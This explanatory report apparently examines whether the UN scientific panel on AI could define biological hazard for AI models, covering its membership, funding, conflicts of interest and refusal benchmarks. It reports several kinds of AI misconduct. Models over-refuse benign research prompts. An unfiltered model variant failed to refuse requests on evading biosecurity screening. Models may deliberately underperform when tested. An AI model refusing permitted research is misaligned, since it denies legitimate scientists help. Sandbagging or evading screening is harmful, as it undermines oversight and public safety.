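# The UN scientific panel on AI and proposals for an international expert body on AI and biological risk

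## Why an international body might define biological hazard for AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. It presents a yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that the same resolution created. One of the risks in their field is that an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, though neither body is specifically about biology. The European Commission's explanation of the EU's AI law gives lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

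AI companies already try to prevent this, so they have to decide which biological data, knowledge or capabilities a model should not hold or give out freely. That amounts to defining biological hazard, but the companies have no agreed definition. An international body might write one. The candidates are the UN panel, an advisory body under the treaty that bans biological weapons, and a new institution devoted only to this subject.

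The concern here is biosecurity, which means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology, whereas biosafety means preventing accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), points out that the two overlap in practice, because controlling who may handle a dangerous material makes both theft and accidents less likely.

### Dual use

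Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Vaccine research is the usual example, because a vaccine designer has to understand a virus's structure and how it causes disease, and someone hoping to make a virus more dangerous would want to understand the same things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI companies, says that knowledge of biological sequences and pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine development, but could also let it assist someone who wants to modify a pathogen. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information behind a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, 2026).

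Defining a hazard by excluding a whole topic doesn't work, because it would also exclude vaccine research. Where the line is drawn can greatly change what gets blocked. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) ran three keyword filters over CORD-19, a large public collection of coronavirus research articles. A short list of precise terms removed 0.46% of the records, a longer human-curated list of biosafety terms removed 20.87%, and a comprehensive list removed 70.40%. They then used the lists to screen 60 questions, half of them harmful. The short list let through 17 of the 30 harmful questions and blocked one harmless question. The comprehensive list let through only 8 harmful questions but blocked 13 harmless ones.

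These were three attempts at the same job on the same articles, and the widest deleted about 150 times as much as the narrowest. Keyword matching is crude, though, and 60 questions is a small test. The removal rates also don't measure how much of the deleted text was dangerous, which was presumably very little in a collection of published articles.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text and answers in text. The worry is that it could explain, instruct or troubleshoot in ways that help someone cause harm. A biological AI model learns from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences. Evo 2, for instance, works with genomes and can predict the effects of a genetic variation, while ESM3 works with proteins. The worry with these models is a dangerous prediction or design, which may be a string of letters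 that means nothing to a lay reader.

Developers routinely train language models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the equivalent safeguard for biological models as purely theoretical, partly because it is hard to know what a "dangerous output" would be.

The two kinds of model now also work together. Many biological models require expertise, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, run it from a command line and interpret the output. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an AI agent, a system that uses a general-purpose model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, can do part of this work. The Forum is concerned that the combination may have capabilities that examining either model alone would not reveal. A definition of hazard that covers only text, or only sequences,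 would miss these capabilities.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) found the Act's wording ambiguous on whether models like ESM3 count, but they think it would be desirable to include them.

### Where developers need a definition

A developer needs a hazard definition when choosing training data, removing knowledge after training, deciding which requests the model should refuse, and testing the model before release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 map of current practice, also lists monitoring of use and control over who gets access. Both require much the same definition as refusal does, since a company has to know what to monitor for and what to withhold.

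The choice of training data comes first and is the hardest to revise, because adding or removing data later means more training. Language models learn from collections of at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses a list of blocked terms to flag suspicious documents, which a machine-learning classifier then reviews. Somebody has to write the list and decide what the classifier should look for. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering has been the main safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the developers of ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, excluded a large set of viral proteins.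 Each team chose its own broad exclusions, and further training on the excluded material can restore some of the lost capability.

Removing knowledge from a finished model is called unlearning. A developer might train the model further to overwrite particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort can sometimes reverse this, and that a model may infer the missing knowledge from related facts it still has. A definition of biological hazard used for unlearning therefore has to specify how much related biology to remove. The Forum's example of a domain to unlearn is virology, which is also the source of much of the knowledge behind vaccines.

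The best evidence that developers disagree comes from their models' refusals. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) argue that "hazardous" information has no clear definition, and propose one. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three tiers. The top tier (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of topics with catastrophic potential, which a model should refuse for general users. The middle tier (149) covers research with notable potential for misuse that verified scientists should be able to access. The remaining 144 prompts are benign, some deliberately borderline, and a model should answer them all. The team tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and only 10 of these prompts drew a refusal from every model. The model that refused most also refused about a quarter of the benign prompts.

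Newer models still differ in how often they refuse prompts. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the benchmark, compares two of them in early November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts and answered 56.7% of the benign ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused about 80% of the high-risk prompts and answered nearly all the benign ones. Both models' results had changed in the preceding weeks. Opus 5.5 had answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October, and Grok 4.7 had refused 88.5% of the high-risk ones at the start of October.

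These scores measure agreement with SecureBio's definition. They count whether a model gave the substance of an answer, without checking that the answer was accurate or would help anyone in a laboratory. So they are weak evidence about danger, but quite strong evidence that the companies are working from different definitions.

Testing before release needs a definition too, because a tester has to know what counts as a failure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such assessment of an OpenAI model. The testers got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. They found that an early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. With the normal safeguards running, the model had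 refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all the requests with the filters off. The test changed the product because the testers had already decided which requests a model ought to refuse, which they had no time to work out during the assessment.

### Who draws the lines now

AI developers mostly define biological hazard themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published their own policies for testing models for severe risks and guarding against them. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder, a physician, objected in *Anthropic report* (2026) that Anthropic had intervened by choice, with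 no legal guardrails in place. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi also calls for more than voluntary safeguards, including clear triggers for action before a crisis.

The EU legally requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks, and an AI Office oversees these providers. Yet GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report those risks. Even with a legal mandate, the Office has trouble comparing companies' results because their methods, baselines and formats differ.

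AI models are also developed and used across borders. The ten developers in the BioTIER study include American, Chinese and French companies, people use their models far from where the companies are based, and anyone can download some of the models and run them on their own machines. If one company refuses a question and a foreign competitor answers it, the refusal does little except frustrate legitimate researchers. Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum baseline that each developer would adopt voluntarily. The argument for an international body is that companies and governments in rival countries would all have to accept whoever writes a shared baseline.

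Developers can reasonably reply that they know their own models and can correct a mistake within days, as the jump in Claude's score suggests. An error in a shared definition would affect every developer using it at once, and an international body might need a year to fix it.

### Assessing, setting standards and enforcing

A science-policy body gathers experts to review the published research on a question, judge how strong the evidence is, and report to governments in terms they can use. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts assess climate research while governments set the scope of the reports and approve the summaries. Besides the UN panel, an existing example for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Australia's Department of Industry, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), describes it as a synthesis of scientific evidence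 by independent experts that makes no specific policy recommendations.

Assessing evidence, setting a standard and enforcing it are different jobs. Suppose several studies find that a model trained without certain viral sequences lacks a worrying ability but keeps the useful ones. An assessing body would report how far the studies agree and how much confidence they deserve. A standard-setting body would say that developers should leave those sequences out of training data. An enforcing body would check whether developers did so and penalise those that did not.

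The UN panel may only make assessments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports and confines the panel to non-military matters. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

Defining biological hazard for AI requires both scientific assessment and a policy choice. Experts can assess the evidence on whether a body of data makes a model more dangerous, but how much vaccine research a society should put at risk to keep that data out is a choice. A panel confined to assessment could answer the factual question, which is probably the harder one to get right. A rule that a model should not hold certain data is a standard, however, and some other body would have to adopt it.

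The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate to verify compliance and no standing scientific body to advise its members, who are now negotiating a mechanism that would provide such advice.

### Three tests and a timeline

The chapters that follow judge each institution by its expertise, its legitimacy and its speed.

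Defining biological hazard for AI requires expertise in both biosecurity and AI. A virologist who doesn't know how companies build models may write a definition that no filter can apply, while an engineer may filter out the wrong papers without a knowledge of virology.

Legitimacy means that governments and the public accept a body's right to rule on a matter. A country that had no part in writing a company's definition might disregard it, even if the definition is excellent.

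An expert body is fast enough if its findings arrive while they can still affect the models they concern. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and handing over its final report. The UN panel must publish one report a year and may add thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single issue. Speed and legitimacy are likely to conflict, since consulting many governments takes time.

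The main dates so far, and those still to come, are these:

- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation to which the United Nations traces the idea of the panel.
- **26 August 2025:** The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which creates the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **February 2026:** The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members.
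- **1 July 2026:** The panel releases its Preliminary Report, which the United Nations (2026) presents as groundwork for a fuller one.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva.
- **2027:** The panel's first comprehensive report is due. The Global Dialogue moves to New York, and the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, at which point it may also decide whether the panel continues on its present terms.

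## How the UN panel's members are chosen and paid for

All 40 members of the UN panel serve the same three-year term, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The resolution that created the panel has no procedure for replacing members or adding new ones partway through. If the panel is short of biological expertise now, it will probably stay short until 2029 unless it brings in outside experts.

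### From open call to appointment

Selection began with an open call for candidates, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. People from any country could apply, and governments could nominate candidates. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the United Nations asked for outstanding expertise in "AI and related fields" and offered no pay. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy, gives a more detailed list of fields, including AI safety, risk assessment, and the use of AI in areas such as health and climate. A virologist who had never worked with AI would have had a much weaker case than a doctor who builds diagnostic software.

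Resolution 79/325 of the UN General Assembly also required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so for as long as they serve. Candidates had to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, which presumably discourages eminent people from lending only their names.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres picked 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. His *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* names three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates, none of which specialises in health or weapons: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture.

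The resolution required Guterres to consider expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, geography, gender and countries' different levels of technological development, and to give "due consideration" to the candidates that governments had nominated. It also barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliation was a late addition. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations capped only nationality, so one company could have held several seats as long as its employees had different nationalities.

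The final list had 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the most the rules allow. Princeton University and ETH Zurich also have two each, and no company has more than one.

Guterres sent his list to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026, as UN News (2026) reported, and on 12 February the Assembly appointed all 40 people on it. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. One co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs.

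The process took 20 weeks from the opening of the call to the appointments, which is quick for the United Nations. Even if the resolution allowed for adding a specialist to address an urgent question, this would be a slow way to find one.

### The vote and the American objection

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. 117 states voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

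The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She urged the organisation to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI governance is not for the UN "to dictate". The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay.

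Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, whose official biography describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the vote covered the whole list, a country that objected to one person could only abstain or reject all 40.

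The American objection matters a lot for the panel's legitimacy, even though it describes the panel's work poorly, since the panel can't regulate anything. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. China voted for the panel, as did nearly every country that voted. But the panel lacks the support of the US government, which has the most leverage over the companies that would have to use a hazard definition.

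Those companies could still adopt the panel's findings voluntarily, and the two American members serve in a personal capacity, regardless of their government's position. The vote would matter more if someone wanted to turn a finding into a rule, because it would give American regulators an obvious reason to ignore the finding.

### How many members work in biology or medicine

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page has a biography of each member, usually two or three sentences long. The table below shows how many members' biographies mention training or work in biology, medicine, public health or biosecurity. It lists people with a medical background separately from people who apply AI to health or biological data, and each person appears only once.

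| What the biography names | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training and work in global health | 1 | Bilal Mateen |
| AI work in healthcare or bioinformatics | 2 | Joëlle Barral, Lior Rokach |
| Biosecurity | 0 | None |
| None of these | 37 | The remaining members |

Mateen trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind and is an expert in imaging and robotics. Rokach, a professor at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, studies machine learning for cybersecurity, healthcare and bioinformatics (the computational analysis of biological data).

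The most borderline case is Adji Bousso Dieng of Princeton, who works "at the intersection of AI and the natural sciences". That could include biology, but her biography doesn't mention it, so she is not counted. Carlos Coello Coello is not counted either, because the "bio-inspired" algorithms he works on borrow ideas from nature to solve optimisation problems and have nothing to do with pathogens.

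Such short biographies leave a lot out. Bengio's, for instance, doesn't mention that he is the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, and other members may well know more about biology than three sentences can show. The count is better evidence about biosecurity specifically, because no member mentions a career in it and anyone who had one would very likely say so.

It would be unfair to call this a mistake in the selection, because the open call asked for AI experts and the UN chose them. The panel's 40 members also have to cover jobs, children's safety, human rights, energy use and much else, so even a generous allocation might have given biological misuse only two or three seats.

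As a result, the panel has more expertise in AI than in biological hazards. If it reviewed a study of a biological AI model trained without certain viral sequences, many members could check whether the comparison between models was fair, or whether a little further training would undo the effect of leaving them out, but very few could judge whether the developers had removed the right sequences, or whether the study's laboratory task was anything like making a weapon.

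Intelligent generalists on the panel can summarise published virology research well when the specialists agree. When the specialists disagree, someone has to decide which of them is more credible, and having worked in the field helps a great deal with that.

### What outside experts could add

The panel can work around the gap because the resolution lets it set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The panel presents its Preliminary Report as a foundation for wider consultation with such experts. A working group on biology might start with Mateen, Barral and Rokach, and ask virologists, biosecurity researchers and people who screen DNA orders to comment on its drafts. This work could begin within weeks, without a General Assembly vote.

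Outsiders could be most useful on questions where little has been published. They could tell the panel which laboratory steps are hard in practice, which experiments measure a real obstacle, and which alarming results specialists have already discounted.

But outside experts who advise the panel informally don't share the mandate that the Assembly's vote gave its 40 members, and they have no formal say in the final text. If they disagree with the members about a biological question, the members' view will prevail, even though the outside experts know more.

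Only candidates and members must disclose their interests. Outside advisers don't have to unless the panel requires it, which could easily become a problem in biosecurity. The people who best understand how AI models might help with weapons often work for AI developers or governments, or test models before release. For example, SecureBio's staff would make valuable advisers, but readers should know about the organisation's work with OpenAI.

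The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* proposed an expert committee with no members who had direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three subject specialists with industry ties. In contrast, the UN's panel includes company employees, and the resolution places no limit on who may join or advise a working group.

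For biology, the Oxford design seems better, at least on this point. It would let the panel bring in scarce expertise for a particular question and leave the final judgement to people whose employers have nothing at stake. But it would have excluded Barral from the panel, a significant loss for the UN because she is one of only three members whose biographies mention any health or biology.

### Who pays, and who does the office work

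The General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which means borrowing staff and money from other parts of the UN system. It also encourages voluntary contributions from governments, the private sector, financial institutions, foundations and other donors, partly to help people from developing countries travel to meetings. These contributions must be public, and the resolution does not bar AI companies from making them.

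The panel has four named donors so far: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund belongs to the philanthropic network that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The Preliminary Report thanks all four for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

The secretariat, which handles logistics, communications and editing, comes mostly from the UN's existing staff. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates it. The Preliminary Report lists 21 people, including Gill. Nine work in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, three are editors from the United Nations University, and nine are rapporteurs on loan from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN human rights office, the UN's industrial development agency and its peacekeeping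 department.

The list includes nobody from the World Health Organization (WHO) or the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which houses the small unit that supports the BWC. Either could have supplied some of the biological knowledge the panel's members lack, and still could, because the resolution lets the Secretary-General draw on the whole UN system.

Many governments wanted to spread the secretariat's work across the UN agencies that deal with AI, rather than put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. Governments did get rapporteurs from several agencies,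 but the office coordinates all the work.

The panel has some protections against interference. The United Nations University employs the three editors, but they answer to the panel on the content of its reports. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. There is a separate, long-running dispute over how far governments should influence the reports.

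### Members from technology companies

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Judging by their biographies, these are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Including large companies outside the United States adds a fifth, Neznamov, who works at Sberbank. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory in China, and several professors on the panel have founded smaller AI companies. No biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

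The UN doesn't pay members, so the professors and company researchers on the panel all depend on their employers for a living. But a university has much less to gain or lose than a company from a finding about which data makes a model dangerous. Google DeepMind, for example, makes the protein-structure model AlphaFold, so it would have a direct interest in how the panel worded any conclusion that governments should worry more about biological AI models.

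Company researchers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how developers filter data in practice and what it costs them. A panel without company researchers might recommend evidence that nobody could collect. Four members out of 40 are too few to control a report by numbers alone, but one well-informed member can have a great deal of influence in a small working group.

Under the UN's rules for "experts on mission", each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers a company telling an employee on the panel what to write, but it does little about an employee who owns company stock or sincerely agrees with the company's outlook.

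Other scientific bodies manage conflicts of interest by having members declare their interests and by setting rules on when a member must step aside. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

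The UN panel requires declarations too, but had not published any when Tucker and colleagues wrote in July 2026. They also found no amounts for the donations, no breakdown between money and in-kind help, and no conditions attached to either. They say none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust.

They want the panel to publish every member's declaration and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal. They also want donations pooled, so that no donor's money could be matched to a particular piece of work. These proposals are sensible and fairly cheap. The main obstacle may be that nobody is clearly responsible for them. Governments set the conflict-of-interest policies of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that resolution 79/325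 contains no process for writing such rules.

### The Byline Times investigation

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies that the panel assesses. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

At least one link between a donor and an AI company was already public. Omidyar Network (2024) announced in April that it, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation had together bought just under 50,000 shares in Anthropic. The shares became available through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Buying existing shares gives the buyer a reason to want the company to do well, even though the company receives no new money. The purchase came more than a year before the panel existed, and Omidyar Network described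 it as support for safe and responsible AI.

If the network still held the shares when it supported the panel, it had a conflict of interest, though probably a modest one. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could benefit if the panel treated Anthropic's approach to biological safety as the model for everyone else. Neither that possibility nor an acknowledgement that conflicts exist shows that the donor influenced a report. Omidyar money is also common in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath it that it had also received Omidyar grants.

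The damage is more likely to be to the panel's reputation. A finding on biological hazard would be harder on some AI developers than on others, depending on how strictly the panel defined the hazard. The developers it hurt would look for a reason to dismiss it, and they could point to the undisclosed sums from an Anthropic shareholder. The panel could make that objection much weaker by publishing the amounts and conditions before it writes anything that affects particular companies.

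## What the UN panel may study and what it has said about biology

The UN panel may consult virologists, but it may not study everything they could tell it about, because Resolution 79/325 limits its work to the "non-military domain". The panel interprets this limit narrowly enough to keep misuse by private groups within its remit, although a biological weapon is, on the face of it, a military subject, but it has written very little about biology.

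### How the military limit tightened

Governments went through five revised drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution in 2025, and the phrase "non-military domain" had a different function in each of the middle three. Draft 2, which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 4 June, applied it only to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that the panel grew out of. The draft recalled that the Compact's commitments were for the non-military domain, then set out the panel's tasks without repeating the restriction. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil-society group that works on technology and human rights, already read this as a limit on the panel and warned on 17 June that the wording risked excluding many dual-use AI systems.

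Draft 3 of the UN General Assembly resolution came out a week later and made the limit explicit, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted at the time. The resolution would now "focus" on non-military AI and not cover military development or use. Draft 4 replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The second change probably matters more. Under draft 3, the panel could have argued that its founding text had a civilian focus but didn't stop it from studying a military use that bore on a civilian question. Draft 4 makes that argument very hard to sustain. The Assembly's president circulated the final text on 19 August, according to the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), and the adopted resolution keeps draft 4's restriction.

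The drafts don't record which governments asked for these changes. Possibly nobody had to argue hard for them, because the Compact already covered only non-military matters, and a panel that came out of it would tend to have the same limit.

The UN discusses military AI separately. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on the subject in November 2025, over American and Russian opposition. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly then adopted one of them by 167 votes to 5 and agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that many discussions of AI and international security are still exploratory.

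The United States and Russia may plausibly have supported the limit, since these votes suggest that both prefer less UN attention to military AI. But they voted months after the limit was drafted, and on different texts. A government that wanted serious talks about military AI could also have supported the limit, to keep those talks away from a panel of scientists.

### Four sentences on biological misuse

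The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has 46 pages before its references. Four sentences in those pages deal with the misuse of biology, and another passage mentions biotechnology without discussing any danger from it.

| Part of the report | What the panel writes | Source it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | AI may let novices do harm in several fields, including biotechnology | None |
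| Section 3.1, long-term trends | AI may converge with biotechnology and quantum computing | None |
| Section 3.4, box on hacking | Advanced models might help private actors spread biological threats | A 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report |
| Section 4.1, evidence gaps | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is unclear | None |
| Section 4.2, mandate | Biological misuse is outside the mandate where it concerns the military domain | Resolution 79/325 |

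The most substantial of these is in section 4.1, which gives seven examples of areas where the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by "non-State actors", meaning anyone who isn't acting for a government. The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy "bioengineered agents", but that the extent of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic "remain poorly understood".

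The first half of that entry is a finding, and a fairly alarming one. It begins with "Studies show" but cites no studies. Most of the other entries in the list have no references either. Elsewhere in the report, the panel cites research on jobs, productivity and energy use, but almost none on biology. None of the 386 references mentions biosecurity, pathogens or biological weapons in its title. The panel's one sourced sentence on biological risk cites the older update to the International AI Safety Report, although the panel cites the full 2026 edition several times on other subjects.

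Section 3.4, on security, has a box on hacking that runs over two pages and mentions biology once, near the end. The box describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. It also reports that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 to 423 after its developers started using advanced models.

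The panel's non-military limit can't explain this difference, because armies and intelligence agencies hack too. The difference may have more to do with what AI companies publish. A software company can repair a flaw and then describe how a model found it. Protecting a whole population against a new virus takes much longer, so researchers who discover a dangerous biological capability have good reason to keep the details private. That would justify leaving out technical detail, but it's a weak reason to leave out nearly all the evidence.

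The panel says more about the benefits of AI in biology. The executive summary reports that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, that over 3 million researchers use these predictions, and that this has sped up vaccine development. The panel never discusses how someone might misuse a biological AI model.

### General findings that apply to biology

Some of the panel's general findings are relevant to biological hazard, although the panel doesn't make the connection. It observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that they set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. The missing hazard definition is one example of this wider problem.

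The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities. If so, a low score on a virology test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. A pre-release test like the one SecureBio ran on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to allow for this.

According to the Preliminary Report, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so a refusal that works in English may fail in another language. As an example of a language that AI serves badly, the panel cites Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". If a safety filter translates requests before checking them for dangerous pathogens, a similar mistake could let a question about smallpox through.

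The panel finds that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once they have released its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because other people can retrain it. For such models, a hazard definition won't help much if developers use it only to train refusals. They would have to use it earlier, when choosing the training data, and even then someone might later train the model on the data they left out.

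The panel concludes that task-specific AI is easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose AI, but this general finding applies poorly to biology. The panel's main example is medical diagnosis, where existing medical regulation covers new tools, and it cites a 2019 review of digital farming technologies for the general claim. A model that designs proteins is also task-specific, but a company can usually release one without asking a medical regulator. If governments applied the panel's conclusion to biological AI models, they might worry too little about them.

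### What the military exclusion removes

In section 4.2, the panel places malicious uses of chemistry and biology outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". In section 4.1, it treats misuse by non-state actors as a question that still needs research. Read together, the two passages divide the subject mainly by who the attacker is. The BWC, which is about what states may do with biology, covers much of what the panel excludes.

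Evidence about what a model can do hardly depends on who the attacker is. A model that finds a mistake in a laboratory protocol would find it for an army scientist or for a member of a violent cult. But this can help the cult more, because a state weapons programme can employ virologists who would have noticed the mistake anyway, while the cult may have nobody who would. An estimate of the risk therefore needs evidence both on what the model can do and on what its user could do without it. The exclusion removes only the second kind of evidence, and only for users who work for a state's military.

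The panel can't assess whether AI would speed up a government's weapons programme, or how armed forces might use AI to defend themselves against a biological attack. It would also struggle to assess any capability that only a large, well-equipped laboratory could exploit. For example, a set of viral data might help such a laboratory a great deal and a novice hardly at all. Whether developers should leave that data out of training depends largely on the threat from states. The panel isn't allowed to consider that threat, so it could count all the scientific benefits of keeping the data but only part of the harm.

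Some cases are harder to classify, because governments sometimes finance private armed groups and military laboratories publish research on vaccines and pathogens. Classifying studies by their subject, regardless of who paid for them, would be sensible. A military laboratory's test of a commercial chatbot would then count as evidence about a commercial chatbot. A government that disliked the result could still argue that every biological weapon is a military matter, because Drafts 2 to 4 don't define "military". But the panel's reading is more natural, because a terrorist group isn't a military.

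The exclusion therefore matters fairly little for defining biological hazard, because a developer usually can't tell whether a user works for a government, and leaving a sequence out of the training data affects every user alike. The exclusion also hasn't led the panel to avoid dual-use technology in general, which Global Partners Digital feared it might do. The Preliminary Report covers both hacking and mass surveillance.

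The part of the mandate that limits the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research may matter more, because it means the panel isn't in a position to run laboratory trials. If the extent of the biological risk is unclear because nobody has done the right experiments, the panel can point out which ones are missing, but someone else has to do them.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

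The panel could have drawn on much more evidence than it did. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published about five months before the Preliminary Report, has a section on biological and chemical risks. Bengio, now a co-chair of the UN panel, led the writing, and 100 experts contributed. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, summarises that section and gives the main figures.

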